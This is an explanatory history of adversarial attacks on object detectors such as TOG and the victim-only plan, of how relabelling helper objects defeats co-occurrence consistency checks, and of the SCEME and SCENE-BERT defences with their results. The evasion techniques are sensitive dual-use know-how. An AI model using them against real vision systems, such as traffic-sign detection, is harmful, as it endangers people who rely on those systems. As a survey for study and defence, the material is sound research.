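# Context-consistent adversarial attacks on object detectors

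## Background: object detectors and attacks on a single object, 2017 to 2020

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in a photograph and gives each one a box and a label such as "car" or "person". An adversarial attack on a detector is a change to the pixels, usually too faint for a person to notice, computed to make the detector's output wrong. If an attack changes only a car's label to "boat", the detector might report a boat beside a stop sign. Boats are rarely found at road junctions, so a fairly simple program that compares the labels with one another (a consistency check) could flag the result. In a context-consistent attack, the attacker tries to get past such a check by changing other labels too, so that the reported objects fit together. "Context" in this literature means the regularities in which objects appear together in real scenes and in their positions, sizes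 and numbers.

Researchers proposed the first consistency checks for detectors in 2020 to catch slightly older attacks, none of which were designed to account for the rest of the scene.

### What a detector returns

Most early attack papers covered three families of detector. Faster R-CNN (2015) works in two stages. A region proposal network picks out regions that may hold an object, then a second network labels each region and adjusts its box. SSD (2016) and YOLO (usually tested in its 2018 version, YOLOv3) skip the proposals and predict boxes and labels in a single pass. All three are neural networks, so their behaviour depends on their weights, the many numbers set by training. The results below are for detectors of that generation and a few from 2019 to 2021.

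*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the raw output of YOLOv3 as a long list of candidates. Each candidate has a centre point, a width, a height, an "objectness" score between 0 and 1 for whether the box contains an object, and a probability for every label the detector knows. Multiplying the objectness by the highest label probability gives a confidence score. To produce the short list that a user sees, the detector drops candidates with low confidence and, where several boxes cover much the same area, keeps only the best of them.

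Researchers decide whether two boxes refer to the same object by computing their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover, which gives an IoU of 0.67. An offset of 50 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.33. That is too low for the usual correct-detection threshold of 0.5, but high enough for the threshold of 0.3 that some later attack papers use.

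The standard measure of a detector's overall performance is mean average precision (mAP). For each label, it combines the share of reported objects that are correct with the share of real objects that the detector finds. It then averages these scores over the labels. A perfect detector scores 100%.

### The two datasets

Almost every experiment in this field uses one or both of two image collections. One comes from PASCAL VOC, which Everingham, Eslami and colleagues describe as a public set of Flickr photographs with correct answers and standard scoring software, plus a yearly competition and workshop. Its 20 labels cover people, six animals, seven vehicles (including car and boat) and six household objects (including chair and sofa), but not stop signs.

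Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, set out to collect images of objects in their ordinary surroundings. They planned 91 labels but released 80, which are the ones that detectors trained on COCO use. A search for "dog" tends to return a large dog in the middle of the frame, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" and got more cluttered pictures, often with several other kinds of object. How often two labels appear together in COCO therefore depends partly on what they searched for. The average COCO image has 7.7 labelled objects of 3.5 kinds, while the average VOC image has 2.3 objects of fewer than two kinds. Over 60% of VOC images contain only one kind of object, against 10% for COCO, so a false label in a typical VOC image has far fewer other objects to be inconsistent with.

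### Budgets, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is the change that an attacker adds to an image. To keep it faint, researchers set a perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With a budget of 10, a pixel value of 120 may become anything from 110 to 130. Papers write the budget as a limit on the perturbation's L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value.

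In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the detector's internals, including its weights, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks that knowledge but may be able to submit images and see the detector's outputs. In the zero-query setting, the attacker cannot see even the outputs. An attacker without the weights can still attempt a transfer attack, which means computing a perturbation on a surrogate model, a detector the attacker does have, and hoping that it also works on the target detector.

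Attacks transferred poorly between detectors. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), a follow-up to the TOG paper, Chow, Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on Faster R-CNN that cut its mAP on VOC from 67.37% to 2.64%. The same perturbed images lowered SSD300's mAP only from 76.11% to 75.80%, even though the two detectors extract image features with the same type of network. Perturbations computed on SSD512 transferred better, lowering Faster R-CNN's mAP to 35.98%. These attacks were untargeted, meaning that any error counted as success. Getting a second detector to make one particular error is harder. In one example from the TOG paper, a perturbation that made SSD300 label a person and a bicycle as buses made SSD512 report extra objects instead. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) similarly reports that TOG has nearly 100% success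 in the white-box setting but transfers poorly.

### Three things an attack can do

An object detector can go wrong in more ways than an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses three categories of attack from earlier work. A misclassification attack leaves an object in the detector's list but gives it the wrong label, a hiding attack removes a real object from the list, and an appearing attack adds an object that does not exist. Chow and his co-authors call the same effects mislabelling, vanishing and fabrication, though their vanishing attack removes every object in the image. The boat at the junction is an example of misclassification, and most of the later argument about context concerns such attacks.

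The attacks that preceded TOG were blunter:

- DAG, by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, gives every proposed region a randomly chosen wrong label and pushes all of them towards those labels together, which took one version of Faster R-CNN from 69.14% mAP to 5.92%.
- RAP, by Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, disrupts the region proposal network itself, by lowering the scores of good proposals and distorting their boxes.
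- UEA, by Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, trains a separate network to produce perturbations in about 0.01 seconds per image, against 9.3 seconds for DAG.

None of the three attacks lets the attacker pick one object and choose its new label. UEA transferred better than the others, which Chow's follow-up paper attributes to its heavier distortion. UEA's largest pixel change was about eleven times that of TOG.

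### TOG, step by step

In TOG (targeted adversarial objectness gradient), the attacker keeps the detector's weights fixed and adjusts the image until the output matches a wrong answer. This reverses ordinary training, which adjusts the weights until the output matches the correct answers for a fixed set of images.

The attacker first writes down the desired output, O\*. For vanishing, O\* is an empty list. For mislabelling, it is the detector's own list for the clean image, with the same boxes and new labels. (Fabrication is the exception: the attacker takes the detector's correct list and pushes the output away from it.)

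The attacker next needs to measure how far the current output is from O\*, and can use the detector's existing training loss to do so. This loss adds up errors in objectness, box position and size, and label probabilities, so a low loss against O\* means that the detector's output is close to what the attacker wants.

The attacker then calculates the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel whether raising its value would raise or lower the loss. TOG keeps only the sign. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same small step in the direction that lowers the loss, however weak its influence. After the step, any pixel that has strayed further from its original value than the budget allows goes back to the limit. The whole update is:

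```
x'(t+1) = clip[ x'(t) − α · sign( ∂L(x'(t); O*, W) / ∂x'(t) ) ]
```

Here x'(t) is the image after t rounds, starting from the clean image x. The weights W are fixed, L is the loss, and α is the step size. The clip function keeps every pixel within the budget ε of its value in x. The attacker repeats the update until the detector gives the desired output or a set number of rounds has passed.

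Chow and colleagues used a budget of ε = 0.031, a step of α = 0.008 and ten rounds, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On a scale of 0 to 255, the budget is about 8 and the step about 2, so a pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit in the fourth round. The remaining rounds adjust pixels whose update changes sign as the rest of the image changes.

This was enough for TOG to destroy the accuracy of every detector it was tested on. On VOC, the stronger of the two YOLOv3 models fell from 83.43% mAP to 0.31% under the vanishing attack and 1.41% under the fabrication attack. The mislabelling attack reduced mAP to 4.58% when it gave each object the label that the detector had ranked second, and to 1.73% when it gave each object the lowest-ranked label. Both versions relabel every object in the image, so these figures do not measure how well TOG changes one object while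 leaving the others unchanged. The closest evidence in the 2020 papers is an illustration in which the detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella and still detects the person or the car nearby.

### The victim-only plan

The attack that matters for the rest of this history is a narrower use of the same machinery. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, gave it a convenient notation. Write the labels that the detector assigns to the clean image as X = [x1, x2, ..., xm], one for each of m objects. The object whose label the attacker wants to change is the victim object, here number 1, and the wrong label it is to receive, x1', is the target label. The attack plan is then

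```
X' = [x1', x2, ..., xm]
```

For a street scene with a car, a stop sign and a person, X is [car, stop sign, person] and X' is [boat, stop sign, person]. Adding a box and a confidence score to each entry of the plan X' gives the desired output O\* for the TOG update.

Only the first entry in O\* has a prime, but the loss covers every object in the list. If a step that strengthens the boat detection also weakens the stop sign detection, the loss for the stop sign goes up and later steps bring it back down. The attacker therefore in effect uses part of the perturbation to keep the stop sign detected as a stop sign, which preserves the evidence that the boat is out of place.

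The attack was also fairly hard to carry out. Cai's group ran the victim-only plan on 500 images from each dataset, with two to six objects per image, and computed every perturbation jointly on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. Their fooling rate is the share of attacks after which the detector reports the target label in a box whose IoU with the victim object is above 0.3. With a perturbation budget of 10 on COCO images, the attack fooled Faster R-CNN 29.0% of the time and YOLOv3 32.2% of the time. On six detectors not used to compute the perturbation, the rate ranged from 3.4% to 19.0%. Cai and colleagues attribute the modest white-box rates to the number of objects involved and the need to fool two detectors with one perturbation. That seems right, and it makes the "nearly 100%" in the 2023 review unreliable as an estimate for this version of TOG.

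### Why nobody minded the boat

This is probably due in part to earlier work on adversarial images, most of which concerned programs that give a single label to a picture of one main object. The label can't contradict anything else in such a picture.

The papers on DAG, RAP and UEA and the first TOG paper also measured success one object at a time. They used the fall in mAP, which compares each reported object with the correct answer for that object. A car reported as a boat lowers the score by the same amount at a junction as in a harbour. In their follow-up paper, Chow and colleagues added a success rate for mislabelling, the share of originally detected objects that come back with the intended wrong label in roughly the same box. This rate also scores each object separately. One of their mislabelling attacks made the detector report a person riding a bicycle as a dog on a horse, which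 counts as a success by either measure.

The TOG paper describes mislabelling as a kind of camouflage because the detector draws the same boxes as before and only the labels are wrong. This assumes a viewer who looks only at the boxes, since anyone who read the labels would notice errors such as a dog on a horse.

Cai's group adopted an even narrower rule, with a threshold of 0.3, that covers only the victim object. The plan requires the stop sign to keep its label, but an attack can count as a success even if that label changes. The group also drew each target label at random from those absent from the original image, partly so that an object already in the scene could not count as a success by accident and partly "to mimic the out-of-context attack". A boat at a road junction is close to the typical case in that test, and it counts as a full success.

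## What one changed label breaks: the kinds of scene inconsistency

A person looking at the attacked photograph of the road junction still sees a car beside a stop sign. The boat appears only in the detector's output, where it makes the reported scene implausible.

*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a stop sign with graffiti or stickers that can make a neural network classify it as a speed limit sign. A stop sign usually stands near a stop line, a zebra crossing and a street nameplate. If someone physically replaced it with a speed limit sign, people would recognise that the new sign did not fit the junction. A program that has learned what normally surrounds a speed limit sign could reject the false label for the same reason. The paper claims only that such errors are "often" out of context, and how often a check can catch them depends on which regularities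 it covers.

### Biederman's five violations

In *Scene Perception* (1982), the psychologists Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz listed these regularities as five relations between an object and its setting. They proposed that the five may be enough to distinguish a coherent scene from a display of unrelated objects, and illustrated each with a fire hydrant that violates it. The last column below adds invented examples of how an attack could make a detector report a similar violation.

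| Relation | Fire hydrant that violates it | False label with a similar effect |
|---|---|---|
| Support | It floats in the air | A kite in the sky becomes a fire hydrant |
| Interposition | The building behind it shows through | None, since labels and boxes do not record which surface hides which |
| Probability | It stands in a kitchen | A refrigerator becomes a fire hydrant |
| Position | It sits on top of a mailbox in a street | A traffic light on its pole becomes a fire hydrant |
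| Size | It looks larger than a building | A bus becomes a fire hydrant |

Biederman and colleagues call Support and Interposition physical relations. They call the other three semantic, because a viewer can't judge those without knowing what the object is. They add that even Support depends partly on the object's identity, since birds and balloons don't need a surface to rest on. A relabelling attack changes only the identity that the detector reports. If the detector labels a kite in the sky as a hydrant, the object's location becomes a violation even though the kite hasn't moved.

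People notice most of these violations very quickly. In one experiment, 96 students read the name of an object, saw a line drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, and then said whether the object had been at a marked spot. They missed 24.9% of objects in normal settings and 45.0% of objects that violated one or more relations. In a second experiment, 48 students knew beforehand which object to look at and where, and had to say whether anything was wrong with it. They spotted 88% of the violations and raised false alarms on 10.3% of the normal objects. They missed interposition violations far more often than the other kinds. The researchers deliberately chose blatant violations, so 88% is probably too high for subtler ones.

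The students detected Position violations at least as readily as Probability violations, which counts against the view that people first list the objects in a scene and only later work out how they are arranged. Biederman and colleagues point out that once a viewer has identified a sink, a stove and a frying pan, a fire hydrant is improbable wherever it stands, but a list of the objects in a street doesn't reveal that a hydrant is on top of a mailbox. A consistency check that looks only at which labels appear together has only such a list, so it can test only Probability among the five relations.

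### Context in computer vision before the attacks

Computer vision researchers used these relations to make detectors more accurate well before anyone used them to catch attacks. In 2009 Divvala, Hoiem and colleagues complained in *An Empirical Study of Context in Object Detection* that the field had no clear definition of "context", and listed ten sources of it, including neighbouring pixels, the weather, GPS location and the habits of photographers. The term is still broad. *Context Understanding in Computer Vision*, a 2023 survey, also includes non-visual information. The consistency checks for detectors use a small part of this range, mostly the other objects in the picture and sometimes the background.

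A study by Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) gave good reason to think that context could contradict a wrong label. It found that people recognised objects in low-resolution images roughly as accurately from context alone as from appearance alone.

It is less clear which kind of context is most informative. Galleguillos and Belongie (2010), in *Context based object categorization*, sorted Biederman's three semantic relations into semantic context (probability), spatial context (position) and scale context (size). They considered semantic context the most valuable, reasoning that positions and sizes vary more from scene to scene than combinations of objects do. Divvala and colleagues had earlier tested similar kinds of context and got a different order. They added predictions of object presence, location and size to an existing detector and tested it on VOC photographs from 2008. All three raised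 its mean average precision from 18.5% to 20.5%. Without the size predictions it reached 19.2%, without presence 19.8%, and without location 20.2%, so size helped most.

These differences are small and come from one old detector, and the predictions relied largely on statistics of the whole image without comparing one detected label against another. The differences therefore do not settle which relation would best expose an attack. Ease of use is a clearer guide. Galleguillos and Belongie note that co-occurrence is much easier to obtain and faster to compute than spatial or scale relations, which probably helps explain why the attack papers of 2021 and 2022 began with it.

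Divvala and colleagues also found that context sometimes led their system to discard confident, correct detections, mostly of objects outside their usual surroundings. Any consistency check inherits this drawback, since a check that flags everything unusual will also flag some unaltered photographs.

### What a false label can contradict

The simplest inconsistency is a set of labels that do not occur together. In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) show a real attack meant to make a detector label a chair as a dog. The attack plan assigned random labels to the surrounding objects, and the detector reported a dog, a bus and a bird. The chair was labeled a dog as intended, but the consistency check rejected the image because that combination of labels did not fit the co-occurrence pattern of the VOC training images.

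A scene can also be inconsistent when its labels are compatible but an object is in the wrong place. *GLOW*, by Bao, Liu and colleagues, gives the example of a traffic light at the bottom of an image. Traffic lights and cars often appear together, so the labels alone raise no suspicion, but a traffic light normally appears higher up than a car and has a smaller box. Relative position matters too, since a computer monitor is more likely to be above a mouse than below it.

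Size, shape and distance give further clues. Bao and colleagues mention that poles usually have slim boxes, so a wide box labelled as a pole would look odd. In their transfer-attack paper, Cai and colleagues divide sizes and distances by the length of the image's diagonal so that images of different resolutions can be compared. A 640 by 480 image has a diagonal of 800 pixels, so two boxes whose centres are 200 pixels apart have a distance of 0.25. Measuring many photographs this way gives the usual range of distances for each pair of labels, and the usual heights and widths of one object when another is present.

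Box size is imperfect evidence of a wrong label because it also depends on how far the object is from the camera. Biederman and colleagues point out that a kitchen chair drawn at a fixed size can look smaller than a cup or larger than a refrigerator, depending on how near it seems. A very large box labelled "cup" might be an error, or it might contain a cup held close to the lens.

An image can also contain too many of something. Bao and colleagues give the examples of ten beds and ten stop signs, which are implausible in one picture, unlike ten books or ten apples. Biederman's list has no separate relation for number. Ten beds would presumably count as a Probability violation, but a program that compares labels two at a time would miss it, because two beds in a room are normal. Biederman and colleagues invited proposals for a sixth relation. The most common suggestion was an upside-down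 object, which they rejected because turning an object over changes its features, not its arrangement with other things.

The background can contradict a label even when every other object fits. The boat at the junction would still be on a road if the attacker removed the stop sign. Li and colleagues treat an object's relation to the nearby background and its relation to the whole scene as separate kinds of context. They also expect a detector to give matching labels to overlapping regions that cover the same object, so an attack that changes only some of those regions can leave a disagreement before the detector produces its final list.

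A check that uses only the final list cannot use any of this. The main illustration in the zero-query paper slightly obscures this limitation by showing an attacker relabelling a crosswalk as a boat and a stop sign as water, so that the boat has something to float on. VOC and COCO detectors have no label for water, so the detectors in the experiments treat it as background.

Some contradictions arise only between separate outputs. A detector may report a boat in one video frame and a car in the next, a kind of mismatch that AdvIT, a video check cited in *ADC* (2021), checks for. The boat label may also conflict with the result of another vision task on the same image.

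### Counting which labels occur together

To test for labels that do not belong together, a program needs a record of which labels do, usually a co-occurrence matrix. This is a table with one row and one column for each label. In the zero-query paper's version, the entry G(i, j) is the number of pairs of objects with labels i and j that appear together in a set of training images. The table is symmetric because the order of the two labels doesn't matter.

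Dividing each entry by the total of its row gives the row-normalised form:

```
p(j given i) = G(i, j) / [ G(i, 1) + G(i, 2) + ... + G(i, N) ]
```

Here N is the number of labels. Cai and his co-authors describe the result as the probability of observing label j if label i is observed. More exactly, it is the share of i's pairs in which the other object is a j. Each row adds up to 1, so the value for boat and person is not the share of boat pictures that contain a person. Shares of that kind could be high for several labels at once and add up to more than 1.

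The following counts are invented. They leave out pairs of objects with the same label, which the published matrices include.

| | Boat | Person | Car | Bird | Stop sign | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | – | 40 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 57 |
| Person | 40 | – | 60 | 8 | 25 | 133 |
| Car | 5 | 60 | – | 0 | 30 | 95 |
| Bird | 12 | 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 20 |
| Stop sign | 0 | 25 | 30 | 0 | – | 55 |

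Dividing the boat row by 57 gives 0.70 for person, 0.21 for bird, 0.09 for car and 0 for stop sign. The normalised table is no longer symmetric. A person is the other object in 70% of the boat's pairs, but a boat is the other object in 30% of the person's pairs (40 of 133).

Consider a clean image that contains a person, a car and a stop sign. In the table, person and car have a count of 60, person and stop sign have 25, and car and stop sign have 30. A simple check accepts a list of labels if every pair in it has a count above 0, so the clean image passes. This check is equivalent to requiring the labels to form a fully connected group in a graph of the table.

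Now the attacker changes the car's label to boat and leaves the other labels alone. The person and the stop sign still have a count of 25, and the person and the boat have 40, but the boat and the stop sign have 0, which is enough for the check to flag the image.

If the attacker also changes the stop sign to a bird, the pairs become boat and person (40), boat and bird (12), and person and bird (8). All three values are above 0, so the image passes with two false labels, although it failed with one. The stop sign is now a helper object, which is one the attacker relabels to support the target label.

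The helper's label has to suit every object in the picture. If the street had contained a second car, the bird would have created a new conflict, because the table also shows a count of 0 for birds and cars together. The attacker could have relabelled the stop sign as a person instead, since the person row has no zeros.

A count of zero means only that no training image contained both labels. The two objects may still appear together in real scenes, as when a boat on a trailer passes a stop sign. The defender can make the check stricter by requiring more than some minimum count. With a minimum of 10, the person and the bird would fail the check, which would catch the attack with the helper but also flag an unaltered photograph of someone feeding a bird.

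Even a well-chosen minimum leaves much of the scene untested. In the relabelled image, the "bird" has the box of a stop sign and the "boat" is on a road, but the table cannot reveal either problem. The zero-query paper acknowledges that co-occurrence does not capture relative size, location or the relation between object and background. Bao and colleagues point out that, under such a coarse test, an attacker who only wants a certain label to appear somewhere can use almost any object in the picture as the victim.

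### When changing one label breaks nothing

Some victim-only attacks produce an ordinary list of labels. If an attacker changes the bus to a car in an image of a bus, a person and a stop sign, the result is the same person, car and stop sign as in the clean example above, which passes. Cars and buses appear in the same places and at overlapping heights and sizes, so a check that also covered position and size might well accept the change. Divvala and colleagues found the same limit in ordinary detection, where most of the mistakes that remained after they added context were between labels with similar surroundings, such as buses and cars or cats and dogs. They thought only a better model of each object's appearance would fix these mistakes, but an adversarial attack corrupts that appearance.

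A target label that is common everywhere is also safe for the attacker. In the invented table, any object, including the stop sign, can be relabeled as a person without creating a zero. An attacker who wants the stop sign misread therefore needs to change only that label.

A check that compares pairs of objects cannot work on an image with only one object, unless it also uses the background. This limitation affects a good part of VOC, where most images contain only one kind of object. The experiments by Cai's group do not show how much it matters in practice, because they used only images with two to six objects.

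Hiding attacks get past a pair check because every pair in the shortened list was already in the full list. If the full list passed, the shortened one must pass too. Removing the stop sign from the clean example leaves a person and a car, a pair with a count of 60. To catch such attacks, a defence has to examine places where the detector reports nothing. Li and colleagues trained a separate part of their system on background regions to do this.

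An attack meant to relabel objects can also make some of them disappear by accident, which can help it succeed. In one example from the zero-query paper, the attacker tried to turn a dog, a sofa, a cat and a person into boats. The detector labeled the dog and the sofa as boats and missed the cat and the person. The remaining labels were consistent, and Cai's group counted the attack as a success. They saw objects vanish more often at lower perturbation budgets.

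The same paper roughly shows how often these exceptions occur. One of its methods starts with a plan that contains only the victim object's target label, then adds other objects in later rounds. An attack succeeds if the detector gives the victim object its target label and the full list passes the co-occurrence check. With Faster R-CNN in the white-box setting, the first round succeeded on 60.0% to 66.2% of VOC images at budgets from 20 to 50, and on 48.2% at a budget of 10. So at least that share of attempts left no pair for the check to flag. Relabelling all the objects at random succeeded on only 34.0% to 36.8% of images at the larger budgets, probably in part because each random label could add a conflict.

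The opening round is not a perfectly clean test of the victim-only attack, because Cai and his co-authors also gave the target label to any object whose box overlapped the victim object's with an IoU of at least 0.3, which removes some possible conflicts. The rates on COCO were similar or higher, from 63.8% to 73.4% at budgets from 20 to 50, even though COCO scenes are more crowded. One likely reason is that COCO is much larger, so more odd pairs appear at least once in the photographs used to build the matrix. A single photograph of a boat near a stop sign is enough to change that pair's entry from zero to one.

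## The first checks for inconsistent scenes, 2020 to 2021

Two checks from a group at the University of California, Riverside, use neural networks instead of a co-occurrence matrix to learn from clean images how well an object fits its surroundings. Li and colleagues introduced SCEME in *Connecting the Dots* (2020), and Yin and colleagues followed with SCENE-BERT in 2021. SCEME uses values computed inside Faster R-CNN, while SCENE-BERT needs only the detector's final labels and boxes.

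### How SCEME works

Faster R-CNN proposes hundreds of regions per image, many of which overlap on the same object. It labels each region using a feature vector, a list of numbers describing what the region looks like. SCEME builds a graph from these vectors. Each region is a node, an extra node represents the whole image, and all nodes are linked to each other.

The links represent four kinds of relation, which are those between regions on the same object, between different objects, between an object and its background, and between an object and the whole scene. The system receives no information about which relation holds between two regions. An attention mechanism (a learned way of giving some inputs more weight than others) compares each region's appearance, location and size with those of all the other regions, then adds up the other regions' vectors, weighting each by its estimated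 relevance.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that uses two vectors as "gates", then merges this sum with the region's own vector. The reset gate strengthens or drops parts of the region's original features depending on their relevance to the incoming information, and the update gate sets how much of the original is kept. One GRU merges in the other regions and a second merges in the whole image. SCEME averages the two results and uses the average to predict the region's label and box.

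Li and colleagues trained the system as an ordinary detector, keeping Faster R-CNN's weights fixed. During training, they randomly blanked out parts of the region vectors so that the system would have to rely on the surroundings.

The predictions themselves matter less for the defence than the gates, which record how the surroundings changed the system's view of a region. The region's own vector r and the four gate vectors together make up its context profile:

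```
x = [ r, γu1, γu2, γr1, γr2 ]
```

Here γu1 and γu2 are the update gates of the two GRUs, and γr1 and γr2 are the reset gates.

The last component is a set of auto-encoders, networks that compress their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. An auto-encoder trained on only one kind of input reconstructs that kind well and other kinds badly. Li's group trained one auto-encoder for each label, on the profiles of clean regions that Faster R-CNN had given that label, and one more for background. To test a region, SCEME runs its profile through the auto-encoder for the label the detector reported, measures the difference between the profile and its reconstruction, and raises an alarm if this reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

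At the road junction, Faster R-CNN labels the attacked car a boat, so the region's profile goes to the boat auto-encoder. That auto-encoder should reconstruct the profile poorly because it learned from boats, most of which had water around them and no stop sign nearby. But the error is a single number, so it can't distinguish between three possible causes: the region's own vector could be unusual for a boat, the gates could be unusual for a boat, or the vector and gates could be inconsistent with each other.

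This training requires no attacked images, which is an advantage over many earlier defences, but it does require plenty of clean examples of each label. COCO has too few for some labels, so Li and colleagues trained auto-encoders only for background and 11 of its 80 labels, which did not include boat.

### ROC-AUC

Choosing a lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean regions. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean cases flagged at every possible threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

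Suppose three clean regions have reconstruction errors of 1, 2 and 4, and two attacked regions have errors of 3 and 5. There are six ways to pair an attacked region with a clean one. The attacked region has the larger error in five of them, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

### SCEME's results

Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the weights and training data of Faster R-CNN and perturbs one object, or one patch of background, without touching the rest of the image. The attacker takes no account of SCEME. These are the scores for ordinary pixel perturbations, with the VOC figure before the COCO figure:

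| Check | Misclassification | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | 0.724 / 0.681 | 0.620 / 0.682 | 0.597 / 0.578 |
| Co-occurrence graph | 0.675 / 0.605 | not applicable | not applicable |
| SCEME, region vectors only | 0.866 / 0.901 | 0.976 / 0.976 | 0.828 / 0.810 |
| SCEME, full profiles | 0.938 / 0.959 | 0.981 / 0.984 | 0.869 / 0.886 |

Feature Squeezing is an older defence that ignores context. It reduces the number of colours in the image, smooths it and checks whether the network's output changes, on the assumption that these steps will destroy a delicate perturbation. The co-occurrence graph is related to the matrix in the previous section. It combines how often labels appear together in the training data with the detector's confidence in each label. It has no statistics for background, so it can't deal with hiding or appearing attacks.

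The researchers also simulated physical attacks by digitally adding printable stickers to objects, and SCEME scored between 0.968 and 0.989 on these. Nine of its twelve scores are above 0.95, the level that *ADC* later cited before showing how to defeat the system. Appearing attacks made with pixel perturbations were the hardest to detect. SCEME detected them more easily when the invented object overlapped a real one. On VOC, its score rose from 0.748 with no overlap to 0.924 at an IoU between 0.4 and 0.5.

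### How much of this is context?

Context may contribute less to SCEME's detection than the paper's title suggests. The version that used only the region's own vector scored 0.901 for misclassification on COCO, against 0.959 for the full profile, so most of the improvement over the older methods did not depend on the gates. The plain co-occurrence graph scored 0.605, worse than Feature Squeezing. The region vector does contain some context, however, because the layers that compute it take in pixels from well outside the region, as Li and colleagues point out.

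SCEME's score for misclassification was highest on images with a single object in both datasets. On VOC, it was 0.927 with one object, between 0.888 and 0.901 with two to five, and 0.912 with six. On COCO, it fell from 0.976 with one object to 0.891 with four, then rose to 0.965 with six. These results are harder to explain by objects that don't belong together. If that were the main clue, single-object images should have the lowest scores, because their labels can conflict only with the background.

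Li's group attribute the dip to object size. Objects are smaller in crowded images, so fewer proposed regions cover each one, and SCEME has less chance to find inconsistencies between overlapping regions. With still more objects, the relations between them make up for this loss. The COCO results fit the first part of this explanation well, with the misclassification score rising from 0.896 for objects with the fewest proposed regions to 0.988 for those with the most. Much of SCEME's advantage therefore seems to come from comparing many regions covering the same object, which a check on the final list of labels cannot do.

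### SCENE-BERT: a scene as a sentence

SCEME works only with detectors that propose regions the way Faster R-CNN does, and any change to the detector requires retraining. Yin and colleagues, who included four of SCEME's eight authors, wanted a check that would also work with YOLO. They turned the detector's output into a sentence in an artificial language and used a language model to check whether the sentence was plausible.

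Each object becomes one word, made up of its label and its rough location. The location is the cell of a 3 by 3 grid that contains the centre of the object's box. With 20 labels and nine cells, VOC needs a vocabulary of 180 words, and COCO needs 720. The words go into the sentence in order of cell number. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of an elephant among vehicles. With the cells numbered 0 to 8 from the top left, the sentence is:

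```
<5, elephant> <7, car> <8, car> <8, truck>
```

The model is a version of RoBERTa, a widely used language model that learns by filling in blanks. The researchers trained it on sentences written from the datasets' correct labels, hiding random words for it to predict from the others. It takes only text as input and doesn't depend on any particular detector, so the same trained model can check the output of Faster R-CNN or YOLO as long as the labels are the same.

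To check an image, the program hides each word in turn and asks the model for a list of candidates with a confidence for each. It looks up the word that the detector actually reported, and gives it 0 if it isn't on the list. The consistency score of the whole image is the lowest of these values:

```
c = min over i of f(T, Mi, ti)
```

Here T is the sentence, ti is its i-th word, Mi is the mask that hides that word, and f is the model's confidence in the reported word. The check raises an alarm when the score is below a chosen threshold.

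Suppose the detector reports a boat, a stop sign and a person. The model rates each label based on the other two, and might give the boat a confidence of 0.001, the stop sign 0.002 and the person 0.3 (these numbers are invented). The image's score is then 0.001, the lowest of the three. The true label gets nearly as low a value as the false one because boats and stop signs rarely appear together. In the paper's example of a bus and a toothbrush, the model would replace the toothbrush with a traffic signal or the bus with a cup. A low score is therefore evidence that some label is wrong, but poor evidence of which one.

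### SCENE-BERT's results

Yin and colleagues generated 10,000 attacks of each kind on each dataset (fewer hiding attacks on VOC, which had too few suitable objects), with a perturbation budget of 10 and changes allowed anywhere in the image. They left out images with a single object. SCENE-BERT scores whole images, so for a fair comparison they used the highest reconstruction error among an image's regions as SCEME's score for that image.

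The researchers ran SCEME only on VOC with Faster R-CNN, where it scored 0.93 for misclassification, 0.95 for hiding and 0.87 for appearing attacks. The table gives the scores of the other two checks, with SCENE-BERT before Feature Squeezing:

| Dataset and detector | Misclassification | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.88 / 0.52 |
| VOC, YOLO | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
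| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.60 |
| COCO, YOLO | 0.86 / 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.88 / 0.67 |

The paper summarizes these results as a ROC-AUC above 0.72 in most cases, 12 to 69% higher than Feature Squeezing and only 5% worse than SCEME. This fairly describes the misclassification results but not those for hiding attacks, where SCENE-BERT scored 0.21 below SCEME on VOC and below Feature Squeezing in three of the four comparisons. The 69% gain is also over a weak baseline, since Feature Squeezing scored 0.52 in that case, barely better than chance.

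SCENE-BERT is weak on hiding attacks because it can only detect a missing object through its effect on the words that remain. Yin and colleagues give the example of a watch reported without a person to wear it or a table for it to lie on, but such obvious gaps are probably rare. In a COCO image with seven or eight objects, losing one usually changes very little, which is why the score is 0.55. SCEME does much better because it also examines the regions that the detector has classified as background.

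Location mattered even on such a coarse grid. When the researchers left the cell out of the check and compared only labels, the VOC scores with Faster R-CNN fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for misclassification, from 0.74 to 0.63 for hiding and from 0.88 to 0.84 for appearing attacks.

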